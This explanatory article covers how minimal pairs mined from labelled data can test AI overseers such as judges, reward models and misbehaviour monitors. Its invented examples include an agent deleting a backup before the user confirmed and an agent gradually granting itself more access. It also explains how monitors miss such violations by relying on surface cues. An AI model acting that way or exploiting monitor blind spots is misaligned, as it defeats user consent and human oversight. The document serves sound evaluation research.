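# Automatically mined minimal pairs as tests of AI overseers

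## What a minimal pair tests in an AI overseer

An AI overseer is a model that judges what other models produce. It may grade an answer, flag a harmful reply or search an agent's log for cheating. Companies and researchers use overseers because language models now write far more than people can read. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) calls this use of language models to evaluate and supervise other models "AI oversight". An overseer's verdicts can decide which answers a model learns to give in training, or which agents get to finish their work, so they should depend on a text's meaning rather than its length or tone.

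A minimal pair is two texts, or sides, that differ in one respect, which the tester chooses because it should decide the overseer's verdict. If the verdict changes with it, that is some evidence that the overseer responds to meaning. Writing such pairs by hand takes time. It is faster to search data that people have already labelled for near-identical texts with different labels. Pairs found this way are called mined pairs, and they have all the difficulties of hand-written pairs.

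### Four kinds of overseer

Most overseers take one of four forms:

| Overseer | Example input | Example output |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model | An article, a summary of it, and the question "Is the summary faithful?" | "No" |
| Reward model | "Name a color of the rainbow", with the answer "green" | 4.2 |
| Misbehaviour monitor | A coding task, and the log of an agent that made the program quit before the tests ran | "Misbehaviour" |
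| Safety classifier | "How to make a bomb" | "Unsafe: violent" |

A judge model is usually a general-purpose language model with a prompt that explains what to assess. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that score, rank or classify outputs where human grading would cost too much. A misbehaviour monitor is similar. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the monitor receives a task request and either a solution or a step-by-step log, and decides whether the work contains misbehaviour or is benign. Safety classifiers tend to be smaller models trained for one job. The one in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) labels a prompt or a reply as safe, controversial or unsafe, and adds a category of harm.

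Reward models return a number. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, follow the standard recipe: people or automatic checks pick the better of two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$, and training adjusts the scores $r$ so that the formula

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

gives the better answer a high probability of winning. Scores of 2 and 1 correspond to a 73% chance that the first answer wins, and so do scores of 12 and 11. A single reward is therefore no verdict in itself. The tester has to compare the two sides or pick a cut-off.

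### Why accuracy cannot settle the question

In an invented example, a company lets an AI agent tidy its servers but allows it to delete a backup only after the user has confirmed. If the agent reports "I deleted the backup after the user confirmed", it describes acceptable behavior. If it reports "I deleted the backup before the user confirmed", it describes a violation.

Suppose a monitor is tested on 1,000 such reports, half of them violations. The agent also apologises in 450 of the 500 violations, and it apologises for something else in 50 of the acceptable reports. A monitor that looks only for apologies and flags every one gets 900 reports right. So does a monitor that works out the order of events but gets one report in ten wrong. Because accuracy is an average over all the reports, it is 90% for both monitors and doesn't show which method each one uses. The apology is a surface cue,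 a feature that predicts the label but isn't what the label is about.

Real benchmarks contain surface cues to the preferred answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, fitted simple predictors to surface form alone (length, punctuation, formatting, counts of hedging words) to predict which of two answers a benchmark labels as better. Chance accuracy is 50%, and the predictors reached 54.7% on RM-Bench, 62.4% on both versions of RewardBench and 67.4% on MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes. A judge that scores 90% on these benchmarks must be using something more than those cues, but the score alone isn't enough to tell what.

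An overseer's stated reasons are weak evidence of what drove its verdict, even when they sound sensible. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested six judge models, most of them now well behind the frontier. They kept two answers fixed, labelled one as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, and then swapped the labels. The swap moved GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points on factual questions and Claude 3 Haiku's by 71 points on creative writing. In both cases, the written justifications never mentioned the dates.

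### Flip pairs and same-verdict pairs

A minimal pair tests an overseer's behaviour by changing one thing in the text and checking the effect on the verdict. Linguists have long used this method. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which the two sequences differ in a single token (a word or part of one) and only one is acceptable. A language model passes if it gives the acceptable sequence the higher probability. The definition has to be looser for overseers, since the label concerns conduct or quality instead of grammar, and the deciding difference may take a whole phrase.

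The two backup sentences form a flip pair, which means they should receive different verdicts. A monitor that passes both or flags both misses a change of meaning that matters. The sentences in a same-verdict pair, such as "I deleted the backup after the user confirmed" and "Once the user had confirmed, I deleted the backup", differ in wording but should receive the same verdict. A monitor that flags only one of them is sensitive to wording.

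Neither kind is much use alone. A monitor that flags everything is flawless on same-verdict pairs, and Chen and colleagues compare such an instrument to a thermometer welded to one reading. A monitor that changes its verdict at any edit whatever will change it on every flip pair. To catch both, Chen and colleagues report two numbers for a judge $J$, where $x$ and $x'$ are the two sides of a pair:

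$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(x')] \text{ on same-verdict pairs}, \qquad R = \Pr[J(x) \neq J(x')] \text{ on flip pairs.}$$

The welded thermometer has $S = 1$ and $R = 0$, and the twitchy monitor has $S = 0$ and $R = 1$. Averaging $S$ and $R$ would give both instruments 0.5 and hide the difference.

Across seven judges, Chen and colleagues found a mean $S$ of 0.945 and a mean $R$ of 0.319, which means the judges usually held steady when they should have but missed about two thirds of the changes they should have caught. The flip pairs came from edits that made a scientific claim overreach its evidence, such as by extending a result from one river basin to all basins. All seven judges were small or inexpensive models, so the gap may differ in size for the strongest judges of late 2026. The edits were also purpose-made, so the result is direct evidence about judges but only indirect evidence about mined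 pairs.

Existing test suites often mix the two kinds. Dev and colleagues' harness uses a language model to rewrite a response so that its correct label flips, and separately reformats, paraphrases, lengthens and shortens the response while keeping the label fixed. In RewardBench 2, the answers "red" and "green" both correctly name a color of the rainbow, so a reward model should not strongly prefer one. They are close to a same-verdict pair, but they differ in meaning as well as wording. Yang and colleagues match 1,505 outputs that contain misbehavior with benign outputs for the same requests. These are flip pairs, but they are far from minimal because the two outputs can differ throughout.

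Same-verdict pairs are easier to produce in bulk, since a script can add typos or change capitals without changing the meaning. Liang and colleagues found no general procedure for edits that change the correct answer. They instead used contrast sets, which are hand-edited versions of existing test items, but had them for only two of their tasks. Mining is appealing largely because pairs with different correct answers are scarce.

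### From a changed verdict to "it tracks meaning"

If a monitor passes the "after" sentence and flags the "before" sentence, the tester should run each sentence several times before interpreting the difference, because many overseers give varying verdicts on identical input. An overseer that chose between the two verdicts at random, with equal odds, would change its verdict on half of all flip pairs. *JudgeSense* (2026) uses repeated runs as a baseline, comparing how often 25 judges changed their verdict when the request was reworded with how often they changed it when the same request was repeated. Rewording reduced agreement below that baseline on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the one that asks for graded scores and by at most 0.057 on the others.

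If the change is stable, the step to "this overseer tracks meaning" rests on three conditions:

- The correct labels of the two sides really differ.
- Nothing else that predicts the label differs between them.
- The text contains what decides the label.

A wrong label can make a monitor fail a pair it judged correctly. For example, a search might turn up "I deleted the backup before the user confirmed", labelled a violation, and "I deleted the backup prior to the user's confirmation", labelled acceptable because an annotator misread it. The labels make this a flip pair, but both sides are violations, so a monitor that correctly flags both gets marked as blind. Purpose-made pairs can be mislabelled too. Of 288 edits that Chen and colleagues intended to change the correct verdict, a majority of three human annotators confirmed 246. For edits that restated a single observation as a standing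 fact, the annotators confirmed only 26 of 45. Even in grammar, where the method is oldest, *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) identifies labels as the weak point, because native speakers do not always share the contrast that the makers of a pair intended.

Whether the labels differ also depends on what the overseer is asked to check. If it is asked to check that reports are grammatical, the backup sentences are a same-verdict pair.

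The condition about other cues is hard to satisfy. An apology attached only to the "before" sentence would spoil the pair. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) removes such leaks from truthfulness benchmarks, tracking cues as simple as word count, hedging and whether an answer opens with a negation. But the word that carries the meaning can also be a cue. If "before" appears mostly in violations, a monitor can learn to flag the word without checking the order of events. The Qwen Team faced a similar problem in training data, and paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" to stop their classifier from treating "make" as a danger sign. This addresses "make", but a classifier could still label both prompts correctly by flagging the word "bomb".

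Turning the sentence around helps. The table gives the correct verdict on four reports, along with the verdicts of two defective monitors:

| Report | Correct verdict | Monitor that flags "before" | Monitor that assumes events happened in the order of mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| I deleted the backup after the user confirmed | acceptable | acceptable | violation |
| I deleted the backup before the user confirmed | violation | violation | violation |
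| The user confirmed before I deleted the backup | acceptable | violation | acceptable |
| The user confirmed after I deleted the backup | violation | acceptable | acceptable |

The keyword monitor judges both items in the original pair correctly. In the reversed pair, its verdict also changes between the two items, but both verdicts are wrong. A tester who counts changes without checking their direction would therefore give it a perfect score. The other monitor gives the same verdict on both items in each flip pair.

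There is some evidence of that last defect in models. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on the order of events in narratives. GPT-6-Luna got 43.6% of before/after relations right when the text told events in order and 28.2% when it told them in reverse, and the other three models also did worse on reversed relations. For three of the four models, about three quarters of the errors on reversed relations matched the order in which the text told the events. A regression with controls found no significant effect of reversal, but its design could not have detected one. The acceptable backup sentence is reversed in this way, since it mentions the deletion first.

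The remaining condition is that the overseer must see the context that determines the label. Perhaps the user had written an hour earlier, "Delete the old backup once the copy finishes, and I'll confirm tomorrow that the copy opens." Then deleting the backup before the user confirmed was what the user wanted. An annotator with the whole conversation would label the sentence acceptable, an annotator with the sentence alone would probably call it a violation, and an overseer that sees only the sentence can't tell which label is right. Such a pair is undecidable for that overseer, and a correct verdict on it is luck or a guess about what usually happens. Such cases are common enough in safety data that the Qwen Team gave their classifier a "controversial" label for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose policy applies.

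### Embeddings and cosine similarity

To find pairs automatically, a program needs a number for how alike two texts are. The usual way to get one starts with an embedding, a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text. Each list acts as an arrow from the origin, and cosine similarity measures the angle between two arrows $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

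The top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom line divides by the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model assigns (4, 3) to "I deleted the backup after the user confirmed" and (3, 4) to the same sentence with "before" in place of "after". Both vectors have length $\sqrt{16+9} = 5$, and their dot product is $4 \times 3 + 3 \times 4 = 24$, so their cosine is $24/25 = 0.96$. Suppose a looser paraphrase of the "after" sentence, "With the user's go-ahead, I removed the old copy", gets (5, 12), which has length 13. Its cosine with the "after" sentence is $(20 + 36)/65$, or about 0.86. An unrelated sentence at (−3, 4) has a cosine of 0 with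 the "after" sentence. With these invented numbers, the violation is closer to the acceptable report than the paraphrase is.

Actual embeddings can behave this way. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a long sentence about grant funding that "may be available" with a copy in which it "may very well be available". Under SONAR, a sentence-embedding model, the two sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) traces part of the problem to the usual definition of semantic similarity, which is based mainly on topic and leaves out negation.

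Embeddings place a sentence close to a near-copy with the opposite verdict. This is a defect for most uses, but a search for flip pairs can use it to find similar sentences, then use the existing labels to select the pairs that disagree. The cosine similarity alone doesn't show whether those labels are right, which words differ, or what the rest of the conversation contained.

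## How near-duplicate pairs are mined from labelled data

A program that mines flip pairs can match near-identical texts by comparing their embeddings or by following a link recorded when the texts were made, such as a web page's edit history.

### The embedding search, step by step

The search has three settings: the similarity threshold t (the cosine above which two texts count as near-duplicates), the number of neighbours k to fetch for each text, and a cap c on how many pairs one text can appear in.

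```
for each text: strip boilerplate and extra spacing
merge exact copies; discard a text if its copies have different labels
embed each remaining text

for each text a:
    for each b among the k nearest texts with a different label:
        if cosine(a, b) > t: add {a, b} to candidates

for each {a, b} in candidates, most similar first:
    if a and b are each in fewer than c pairs: add {a, b} to pairs

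read a random sample of pairs by hand
```

The cleaning matters because agent logs that all open with the same page of instructions look similar to one another. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, strip templates and fixed instructions from prompts before embedding them for this reason. Differences in spacing can also hide copies. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, examined a dataset of insecure code whose makers had already removed duplicates, and found that 3.3% of the test functions still had exact copies in the training data. The earlier clean-up had missed them mostly because their spacing differed.

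Unless they are removed, exact copies with different labels would rank at the top of the list, with a cosine similarity of 1. They are useless as flip pairs because an overseer that sees only the text cannot tell the two sides apart. Ding and colleagues found identical functions with contradictory labels in BigVul, a widely used collection of code fixes.

The program should look for neighbours only among texts with a different label. If it fetches the k nearest texts of any kind and filters by label afterwards, near-copies with the same label can fill all k places. Near-copies are common in safety data. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that over 45% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench were near-identical at a threshold of 0.95.

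The labels must also come from a source other than the overseer. *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) includes an early version of this search, which uses a classifier's own predictions as labels and pairs each item with its nearest neighbour on the other side of the classifier's boundary. That suits a study of the boundary, but it would invalidate a test of an overseer, because the overseer's verdicts would differ within every pair by construction.

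The cap limits how many pairs a text can appear in, because one text can be a near neighbour of many others. According to the documentation for Sentence Transformers' *Paraphrase Mining*, a common pair-mining tool, its output can contain both (A, B) and (B, C). Without a cap, one mislabelled report with 200 close neighbours could spoil 200 pairs. Even with a cap of one pair per text, three near-copies of a request can still be paired with three near-copies of its harmless counterpart, so the tester gets the same comparison three times. For collections as repetitive as AdvBench, the cap should apply to whole groups of near-copies.

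The invented vectors for the backup reports show how the settings interact. "I deleted the backup after the user confirmed" had the vector (4, 3), the "before" version had (3, 4), and "With the user's go-ahead, I removed the old copy" had (5, 12). With a threshold of 0.95, the search gives:

| Pair | Cosine | Labels | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "after" and "before" | 0.96 | different | candidate |
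| "go-ahead" and "before" | 0.97 | different | candidate |
| "after" and "go-ahead" | 0.86 | same | rejected |

Both candidate pairs contain the "before" report, so with a cap of one pair per report, the program can keep only one of them. It keeps the pair with the higher cosine similarity, whose two texts share hardly any wording, and discards the pair that differs in a single word. A tester who wants minimal pairs should rank the candidates by shared wording, or at least require a minimum amount of it.

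The hand check estimates how many pairs are fit for use. The estimate is rough unless the sample is large: if 10 of 100 sampled pairs are bad, the true share of bad pairs could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 17%. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* describes the risk of using a language model for this check: if the validating model and the tested model prefer the same sentences, validation removes the pairs that the tested model would have failed. The study had three language models vote on 348 English and 1,693 Quebec French pairs for which every individual human judgment was available, and found that this validation made the benchmarks easier for language models. Models also disagree with each other. When Song and colleagues had models from three companies check suspicious preference labels, all three agreed on only 48% of cases.

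### Why the search needs embeddings, and when it needs shortcuts

A collection of $n$ texts contains $n(n-1)/2$ possible pairs, which is 49,995,000 for 10,000 texts. *Sentence-BERT* (2019), which introduced a popular way of embedding sentences, estimates that BERT, an early language model, would need about 65 hours to process all those pairs on a single graphics card. Embedding all 10,000 sentences takes about five seconds and computing the cosines takes about a hundredth of a second, so the program can compare every pair in a collection of this size.

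The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the collection's size, though. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains 160,800 training records, each a human comparison of two chatbot answers, which makes 12.9 billion possible pairs of records. A site with 40 million questions, roughly the size of Quora when *Sentence-BERT* appeared, has 800 trillion possible pairs of questions.

For collections on that scale, programs use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which skips most of the comparisons. *The Faiss library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes the options in Meta's search software. Exact methods designed to avoid some comparisons give no speed-up when the vectors have many entries, as text embeddings do. HNSW, a popular approximate method, links each vector to some of its neighbours in advance, then searches by moving along the links towards the closest match. Song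 and colleagues used it to fetch the 15 nearest neighbours of each record.

Such a search can miss neighbours. The usual measure is recall, the share of true neighbours that the search returns. A miner with 90% recall misses about a tenth of the pairs it could have found, which usually matters little when there are thousands. The miner can avoid accepting false pairs by computing the exact cosine for each pair it retrieves.

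By default, the Sentence Transformers tool keeps at most 100 neighbours per text and 500,000 pairs in total, starting with the most similar and ignoring labels. In a repetitive collection, same-label copies could fill most of that quota, leaving little room for pairs whose labels differ.

### Similarity mining on data about overseers

No published study appears to mine near-duplicates by embedding and then test a judge, reward model or safety classifier on them. The closest work is by Song and colleagues, who ran almost the same search on AI training data, but to find labelling errors.

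One of the datasets was HelpSteer2, which has 20,324 chatbot responses graded from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. For each of the 8,433 responses with the top grade, the search covered the records with the most similar prompts. It kept any response graded below 2 that had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the top-graded response. This produced 2,610 pairs with opposite grades.

Song and colleagues looked for pairs in which both responses had the same flaw, making their opposite grades contradictory. They narrowed the search to pairs containing one of 344 top-graded responses that looked suspicious because showing them to a language model as examples made it worse at predicting other top-graded responses. That left 70 pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed a contradiction in 18 of them. It also confirmed a contradiction in four of 70 pairs chosen at random from the rest. Together, these rates imply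 that about 6% of the 2,610 pairs have contradictory grades, but this estimate is very rough because it depends heavily on the four cases in the random sample.

That would leave over 2,400 possible flip pairs for testing a judge, but few are likely to be minimal. A cosine of 0.5 is a loose requirement, and the two responses may answer different prompts. A judge could grade them differently for many reasons.

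The search also needs a label on each text, which preference data lacks. A record in HH-RLHF shows only which of two answers a person preferred, so there is no opposite label to search for among its neighbours. Song and colleagues instead chose the contrasting record by showing each neighbour to a language model as an example and picking the one that most reduced the probability of the recorded preference.

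Other studies use parts of the method. *Safe-Embed* (2024) defines the counterpart of an unsafe prompt as the most similar safe prompt, which is what a miner would look for. But it built its test set by having GPT-4 write five safe versions of each of 939 unsafe prompts, changing a few words each time. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) uses neighbours to investigate a vulnerability detector's false alarms. It checks whether repaired functions that the detector wrongly flags lie closer to vulnerable training examples than those it correctly clears, but it does not score the detector on pairs.

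Some research on judges uses "minimal pair" much more loosely. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) study which internal parts of a model produce its ratings. They automatically build what they call minimal pairs by matching items with opposite labels and the same number of tokens. A five-star review can therefore be paired with a one-star review of a different business. The matching rules out length as an explanation for a changed verdict, but almost everything else can differ between the two items.

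### Pairs from a recorded link

Direct evidence is thin, so the best-documented mined pairs come from fact-checking and computer security. Both fields have large archives of texts where a small edit changed the correct label. These archives record which version replaced which, so the miner doesn't need an embedding to match the versions.

For fact-checking, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, built the VitaminC dataset from over 100,000 Wikipedia revisions that changed a fact. They began with about 200 million revisions, mainly to the most-viewed articles and the articles those pages refer to. Most edits fix grammar, wording or formatting, so they used a classifier to pick out the edited sentences most likely to involve a change of fact. Human annotators then examined 304,671 of these and found that 107,056, or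 35%, did involve one; the rest were unusable as flip pairs.

The size of an edit was a poor guide. One rejected edit replaced "stringent" with "drastic" and "seriousness" with "severity", and another swapped the order in which a sentence gave the numbers of deaths and recoveries. Rejected edits like these could serve as same-verdict pairs.

A revised sentence has no label until it is paired with a claim. Annotators therefore wrote two claims for each revision where they could, one that the old sentence supports and the new one refutes, and one with the verdicts reversed. For example, one revision changed the sales figure for the Prius family from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The old sentence supports a claim that sales were under five million, and the new one supports a claim that they were over five million. VitaminC is only partly mined, because the evidence comes from the archive but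 people wrote the claims.

Writing claims in both directions keeps a model from scoring well just by recognising newer sentences, because each version usually supports one claim and not the other. The claims alone also provide little information about the correct label. A classifier that saw only the claims reached 50% accuracy, the same as always answering "supported".

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions, from open-source commits (recorded changes to a program) that fixed security flaws. Each pair consists of a vulnerable function and the same function after the fix.

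It is harder than it sounds to know which function was vulnerable. Earlier datasets applied that label to every function that a security commit changed. But a commit that repairs one function often adjusts others, for instance by changing how they call the repaired one. Ding and colleagues accept a function as vulnerable only if it passes one of two rules:

- **ONEFUNC:** it is the only function that the security commit changed.
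- **NVDCHECK:** the description of the flaw in the National Vulnerability Database, which human experts have analysed, names the function. Failing that, the description names the file, and the commit changed no other function in that file.

If a commit repairs a function called `read_header` and edits two functions that call it, the old practice would label all three as vulnerable. ONEFUNC labels none of them, and NVDCHECK labels only `read_header`, provided the database entry mentions it. When the team checked samples by hand, both rules were far more accurate than the old practice.

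The rules produced 6,968 vulnerable functions, of which 5,480 were paired. Some of the rest had no partner because the fix deleted the function. The team also left out pairs whose versions shared less than 80% of their text. The two versions in each remaining pair also tend to have very similar embeddings. In *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code*, Farhad and Dass (2026) measured an average cosine similarity of 0.9988 between them using CodeBERT, a model for code.

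The table compares what the three kinds of mining hold constant.

| Method | Same on both sides | Free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | Usually the topic, often much of the wording | Author, source, date, length, surrounding context, and the person who assigned the label |
| VitaminC | The claim, the article, and the unedited part of the sentence | Everything in the edit, which may change several facts at once, and the date |
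| PrimeVul | The project, the function, and at least 80% of its text | Everything in the patch, including changes unrelated to the flaw, and the date |

Pairs joined by a recorded link differ in fewer ways than pairs found by embedding search, because the two sides are versions of one text. Anything in the right-hand column can become a surface cue. The date is a particular worry for PrimeVul, since the newer version is always the benign one. If fixes tend to add lines, a detector could do well on the pairs by calling the longer function safe. "Benign" means only that the patch removed the reported flaw, and Farhad and Dass point out that other flaws may remain.

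Data about overseers also contains recorded links. For example, the two sides of each pair in Yang and colleagues' data share a task request. Closer pairs might come from a company's records of replies that staff corrected before release, or of agent runs that someone restarted from a saved point, because the two versions would share most of their history.

### Mining tests only the changes that the data contains

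Mining can find a change of meaning only if someone has already made it as a small edit in the data, so the edits people make shape the resulting test. VitaminC was mined from Wikipedia, whose editors frequently update figures, so many of its mined pairs involve changed figures. Schuster and colleagues sorted 100 claims based on real revisions and found that 48% concerned quantities. About 15% of all the claims based on real revisions were about COVID-19, because the team collected revisions in 2020 and deliberately added every article on the pandemic.

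Other facts hardly ever change. Wikipedia editors have no reason to reverse a correct statement that a president honoured Tom Hanks, so an archive of revisions contains no pair that tests it. To cover such cases, the team had annotators edit evidence sentences by hand, which added 163,180 combinations of claim and evidence. In a sample of 100 claims from the hand-edited part, 58% concerned facts about particular people and things, compared with 23% in the mined part, and only 9% concerned quantities.

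That difference can change a score substantially. An imaginary fact-checker that is right on every claim about quantities and on 60% of all others would score $0.48 + 0.52 \times 0.6$, or 79%, with the mined mix, but $0.09 + 0.91 \times 0.6$, or 64%, with the hand-edited mix. Reporting results separately for each kind of change avoids the problem, provided that each kind has enough pairs.

PrimeVul leaves out flaws that arise from how several functions work together, because there is no single vulnerable function to pair. It also leaves out fixes that rewrite most of a function, because they fail the 80% requirement. The pairs cover only mistakes that people have found, since a flaw nobody has noticed has no fix.

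A tester who mines agent logs should expect similar gaps. Thousands of runs of the same routine task may well include two reports that differ only in whether the user confirmed a deletion. But a run in which an agent gradually gives itself more access over 40 steps is unlikely to have a near-identical, harmless counterpart in the logs. Rare and serious harms are also unlikely to have one, because there are few examples to search. An overseer could pass every mined pair and still be untested on these cases, so the tester has to list the changes of meaning that matter, count the mined pairs for each, and write the missing ones by hand.

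## What an embedding similarity threshold selects

The near-duplicate search keeps two texts with different labels if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. The threshold has no agreed value. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, read the code of nine programs that make decisions with such a threshold and found values from 0.30 to 0.95. *GSM-SEM* (2026), a benchmark of altered maths problems, uses 0.85 because earlier work treats it as a standard cut-off for near-duplicates. For a pair miner, the threshold determines how many pairs the search returns and which changes of meaning those pairs contain.

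### One cosine, several meanings

Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, ran six common encoders (models that produce embeddings) on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. All six ranked the pairs in roughly the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.86, where 1 means an identical order. But a threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with one encoder and 84.5% with another. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

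| Encoder | Pairs accepted at a raw cosine of 0.8 | Precision at 0.8, raw | Precision at 0.8, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 17.5% | 73.4% | 80.3% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 26.1% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 26.9% | 63.9% | 85.0% |
| bge-base | 41.8% | 52.3% | 84.9% |
| e5-base | 82.6% | 29.6% | 84.7% |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 29.0% | 82.8% |

Precision here is the share of accepted pairs that people also rated at 0.8 or higher. With gte-base, the threshold accepts nearly every pair that people rated that high, along with twice as many that they rated lower.

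The encoders differ because some crowd their vectors into a narrow part of the space. Suppose two unrelated texts have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine is 0. If the encoder also gives every text a third entry of 2, the vectors become (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2), and their cosine rises to 0.8 even though the texts are still unrelated.

Some real encoders give even unrelated texts high similarity scores. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (Kulkarni, Harkare and Suresh Babu, 2026) reports that random pairs of user queries had an average cosine similarity of about 0 under MiniLM, a small encoder, and 0.69 to 0.76 under gte-base. The paper studies caches that reuse a stored answer when a new query is close enough to an old one. When the researchers carried a threshold of 0.55 over from MiniLM to gte-base, the cache treated every query as a match. A pair search using this encoder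 and threshold would accept almost any two texts with different labels.

A few entries of an embedding can also vary far more than the rest and so dominate the cosine. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) found this in nine of 19 encoders. On those nine, comparing only the rank order of the entries matched human labels better than cosine did, by about 0.05 in rank correlation. Removing the dominant directions from their embeddings restored most of what cosine had lost. On the other ten encoders, no alternative to cosine helped.

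Contrastive training, which pulls matching texts together and pushes other texts apart, usually spreads vectors out, but E5-Mistral had such training and its vectors are still crowded. Tacheny points to a training setting called the temperature to explain the crowding in e5-base. Training divides each cosine by this number, which was 0.01, so a gap of 0.05 between the cosines of a matching text and an unrelated one becomes 5. The encoder can therefore satisfy its training objective while unrelated texts stay close together.

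### Translating cosines into human ratings

Tacheny's remedy leaves the embeddings alone and fits a curve for each encoder that turns its cosines into human ratings. The simplest curve is a sigmoid, which has an S shape:

$$g(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as+b)}}$$

Here $s$ is the raw cosine, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted to bring $g(s)$ as close as possible to the ratings of 5,749 training pairs. The parameter $a$ sets how far the curve stretches the encoder's range, and a cosine of $-b/a$ maps to a rating of 0.5.

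As an invented example, a crowded encoder might have $a = 20$ and $b = -17$, and a well-spread one $a = 6$ and $b = -3.6$. A raw cosine of 0.8 then gives a calibrated score of 0.27 for the first and 0.77 for the second. A tester who wants pairs with a calibrated score of at least 0.8 would set the raw threshold at 0.92 for the first and 0.83 for the second.

On new pairs from the same benchmark, a calibrated threshold of 0.8 gave a precision between 80% and 85% with every encoder. Two other kinds of curve did about as well as the sigmoid. But the sigmoid flattens out below 1, which is a problem for near-duplicates. None of the calibrated test scores reached 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted nothing. Tacheny recommends one of the other curves for thresholds above 0.85.

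The calibration is also specific to the ratings it was based on. Tacheny applied the same curves to two datasets whose annotators had followed different instructions when rating how related sentences were. For three of the six encoders, the calibrated scores were further from the human ratings than the raw cosines were.

A more basic limit is that calibration can't change which of two pairs scores as more similar, because the curve always rises. In the invented backup example, the "before" report was closer to the "after" report than the looser paraphrase was, and any such calibration leaves it closer. Calibration can make thresholds comparable between encoders, but it doesn't correct an encoder's failure to distinguish "before" from "after".

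### A two-by-two test of wording and meaning

Frias tested how much cosine similarity depends on meaning and how much on wording. The two effects are hard to separate because meaning and wording usually change together. However, a writer can reverse an instruction by adding "not" or swapping one verb, and restating it faithfully in fresh words requires replacing most of the sentence.

Word overlap measures how much wording two texts share. It is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in either. "I deleted the backup after the user confirmed" and the same sentence with "before" in place of "after" share six of eight distinct words, an overlap of 0.75. The paraphrase "With the user's go-ahead, I removed the old copy" shares only "I" and "the" with the original, an overlap of 2/13, or 0.15. In Frias's data, the average overlap with the original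 was about 0.72 for natural reversals and about 0.06 for full restatements.

The remedy is to cross the two factors, so that every original sentence, or anchor, has four variants. With the backup report as the anchor, they could be:

| | Close wording (overlap 0.75) | Distant wording (overlap 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | I deleted the backup once the user confirmed | With the user's go-ahead, I removed the old copy |
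| Opposite decision | I deleted the backup before the user confirmed | Without the user's go-ahead, I removed the old copy |

Frias used ten anchors for each of two tasks: deciding whether two hypotheses are distinct, and deciding whether a rewritten instruction keeps a constraint. The 20 anchors gave 80 anchor-variant pairs. A language model generated the texts. Frias matched the overlap without using any encoder, then computed cosines with nine encoder configurations.

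The results use AUROC, which for the question of meaning is the probability that a randomly chosen same-decision pair has a higher cosine than a randomly chosen opposite-decision pair. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, 1 means that every same-decision pair has a higher cosine than every opposite-decision pair, and 0 means the reverse.

| What the cosine has to separate | AUROC across the nine configurations |
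|---|---|
| Close wording from distant wording, with the decision held fixed | 0.975 to 1.000 |
| Same decision from opposite decision, with overlap held fixed | 0.440 to 0.815 |
| Distantly worded agreements from closely worded reversals | 0.000 to 0.040 |

Cosine similarity detects differences in wording almost perfectly. When word overlap is held fixed, it detects reversed decisions anywhere from not at all to fairly well, depending on the encoder.

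The bottom row imitates data that people write naturally, in which reversals are small edits and agreements are rewrites. Every configuration scores worse than chance there, and in 13 of 18 tests the AUROC was exactly 0. The encoders and the set the pairs come from are unchanged, so the design of the comparison produces the inversion. Frias found a similar inversion in two existing collections, and reports having twice mistaken the effect for a discovery while looking out for it. One mistaken claim was that reversals barely move an embedding. In the unmatched data, a reversal moved it less than a restatement did in all 180 comparisons, but with overlap held fixed, the reversal moved it more in 29 of 36.

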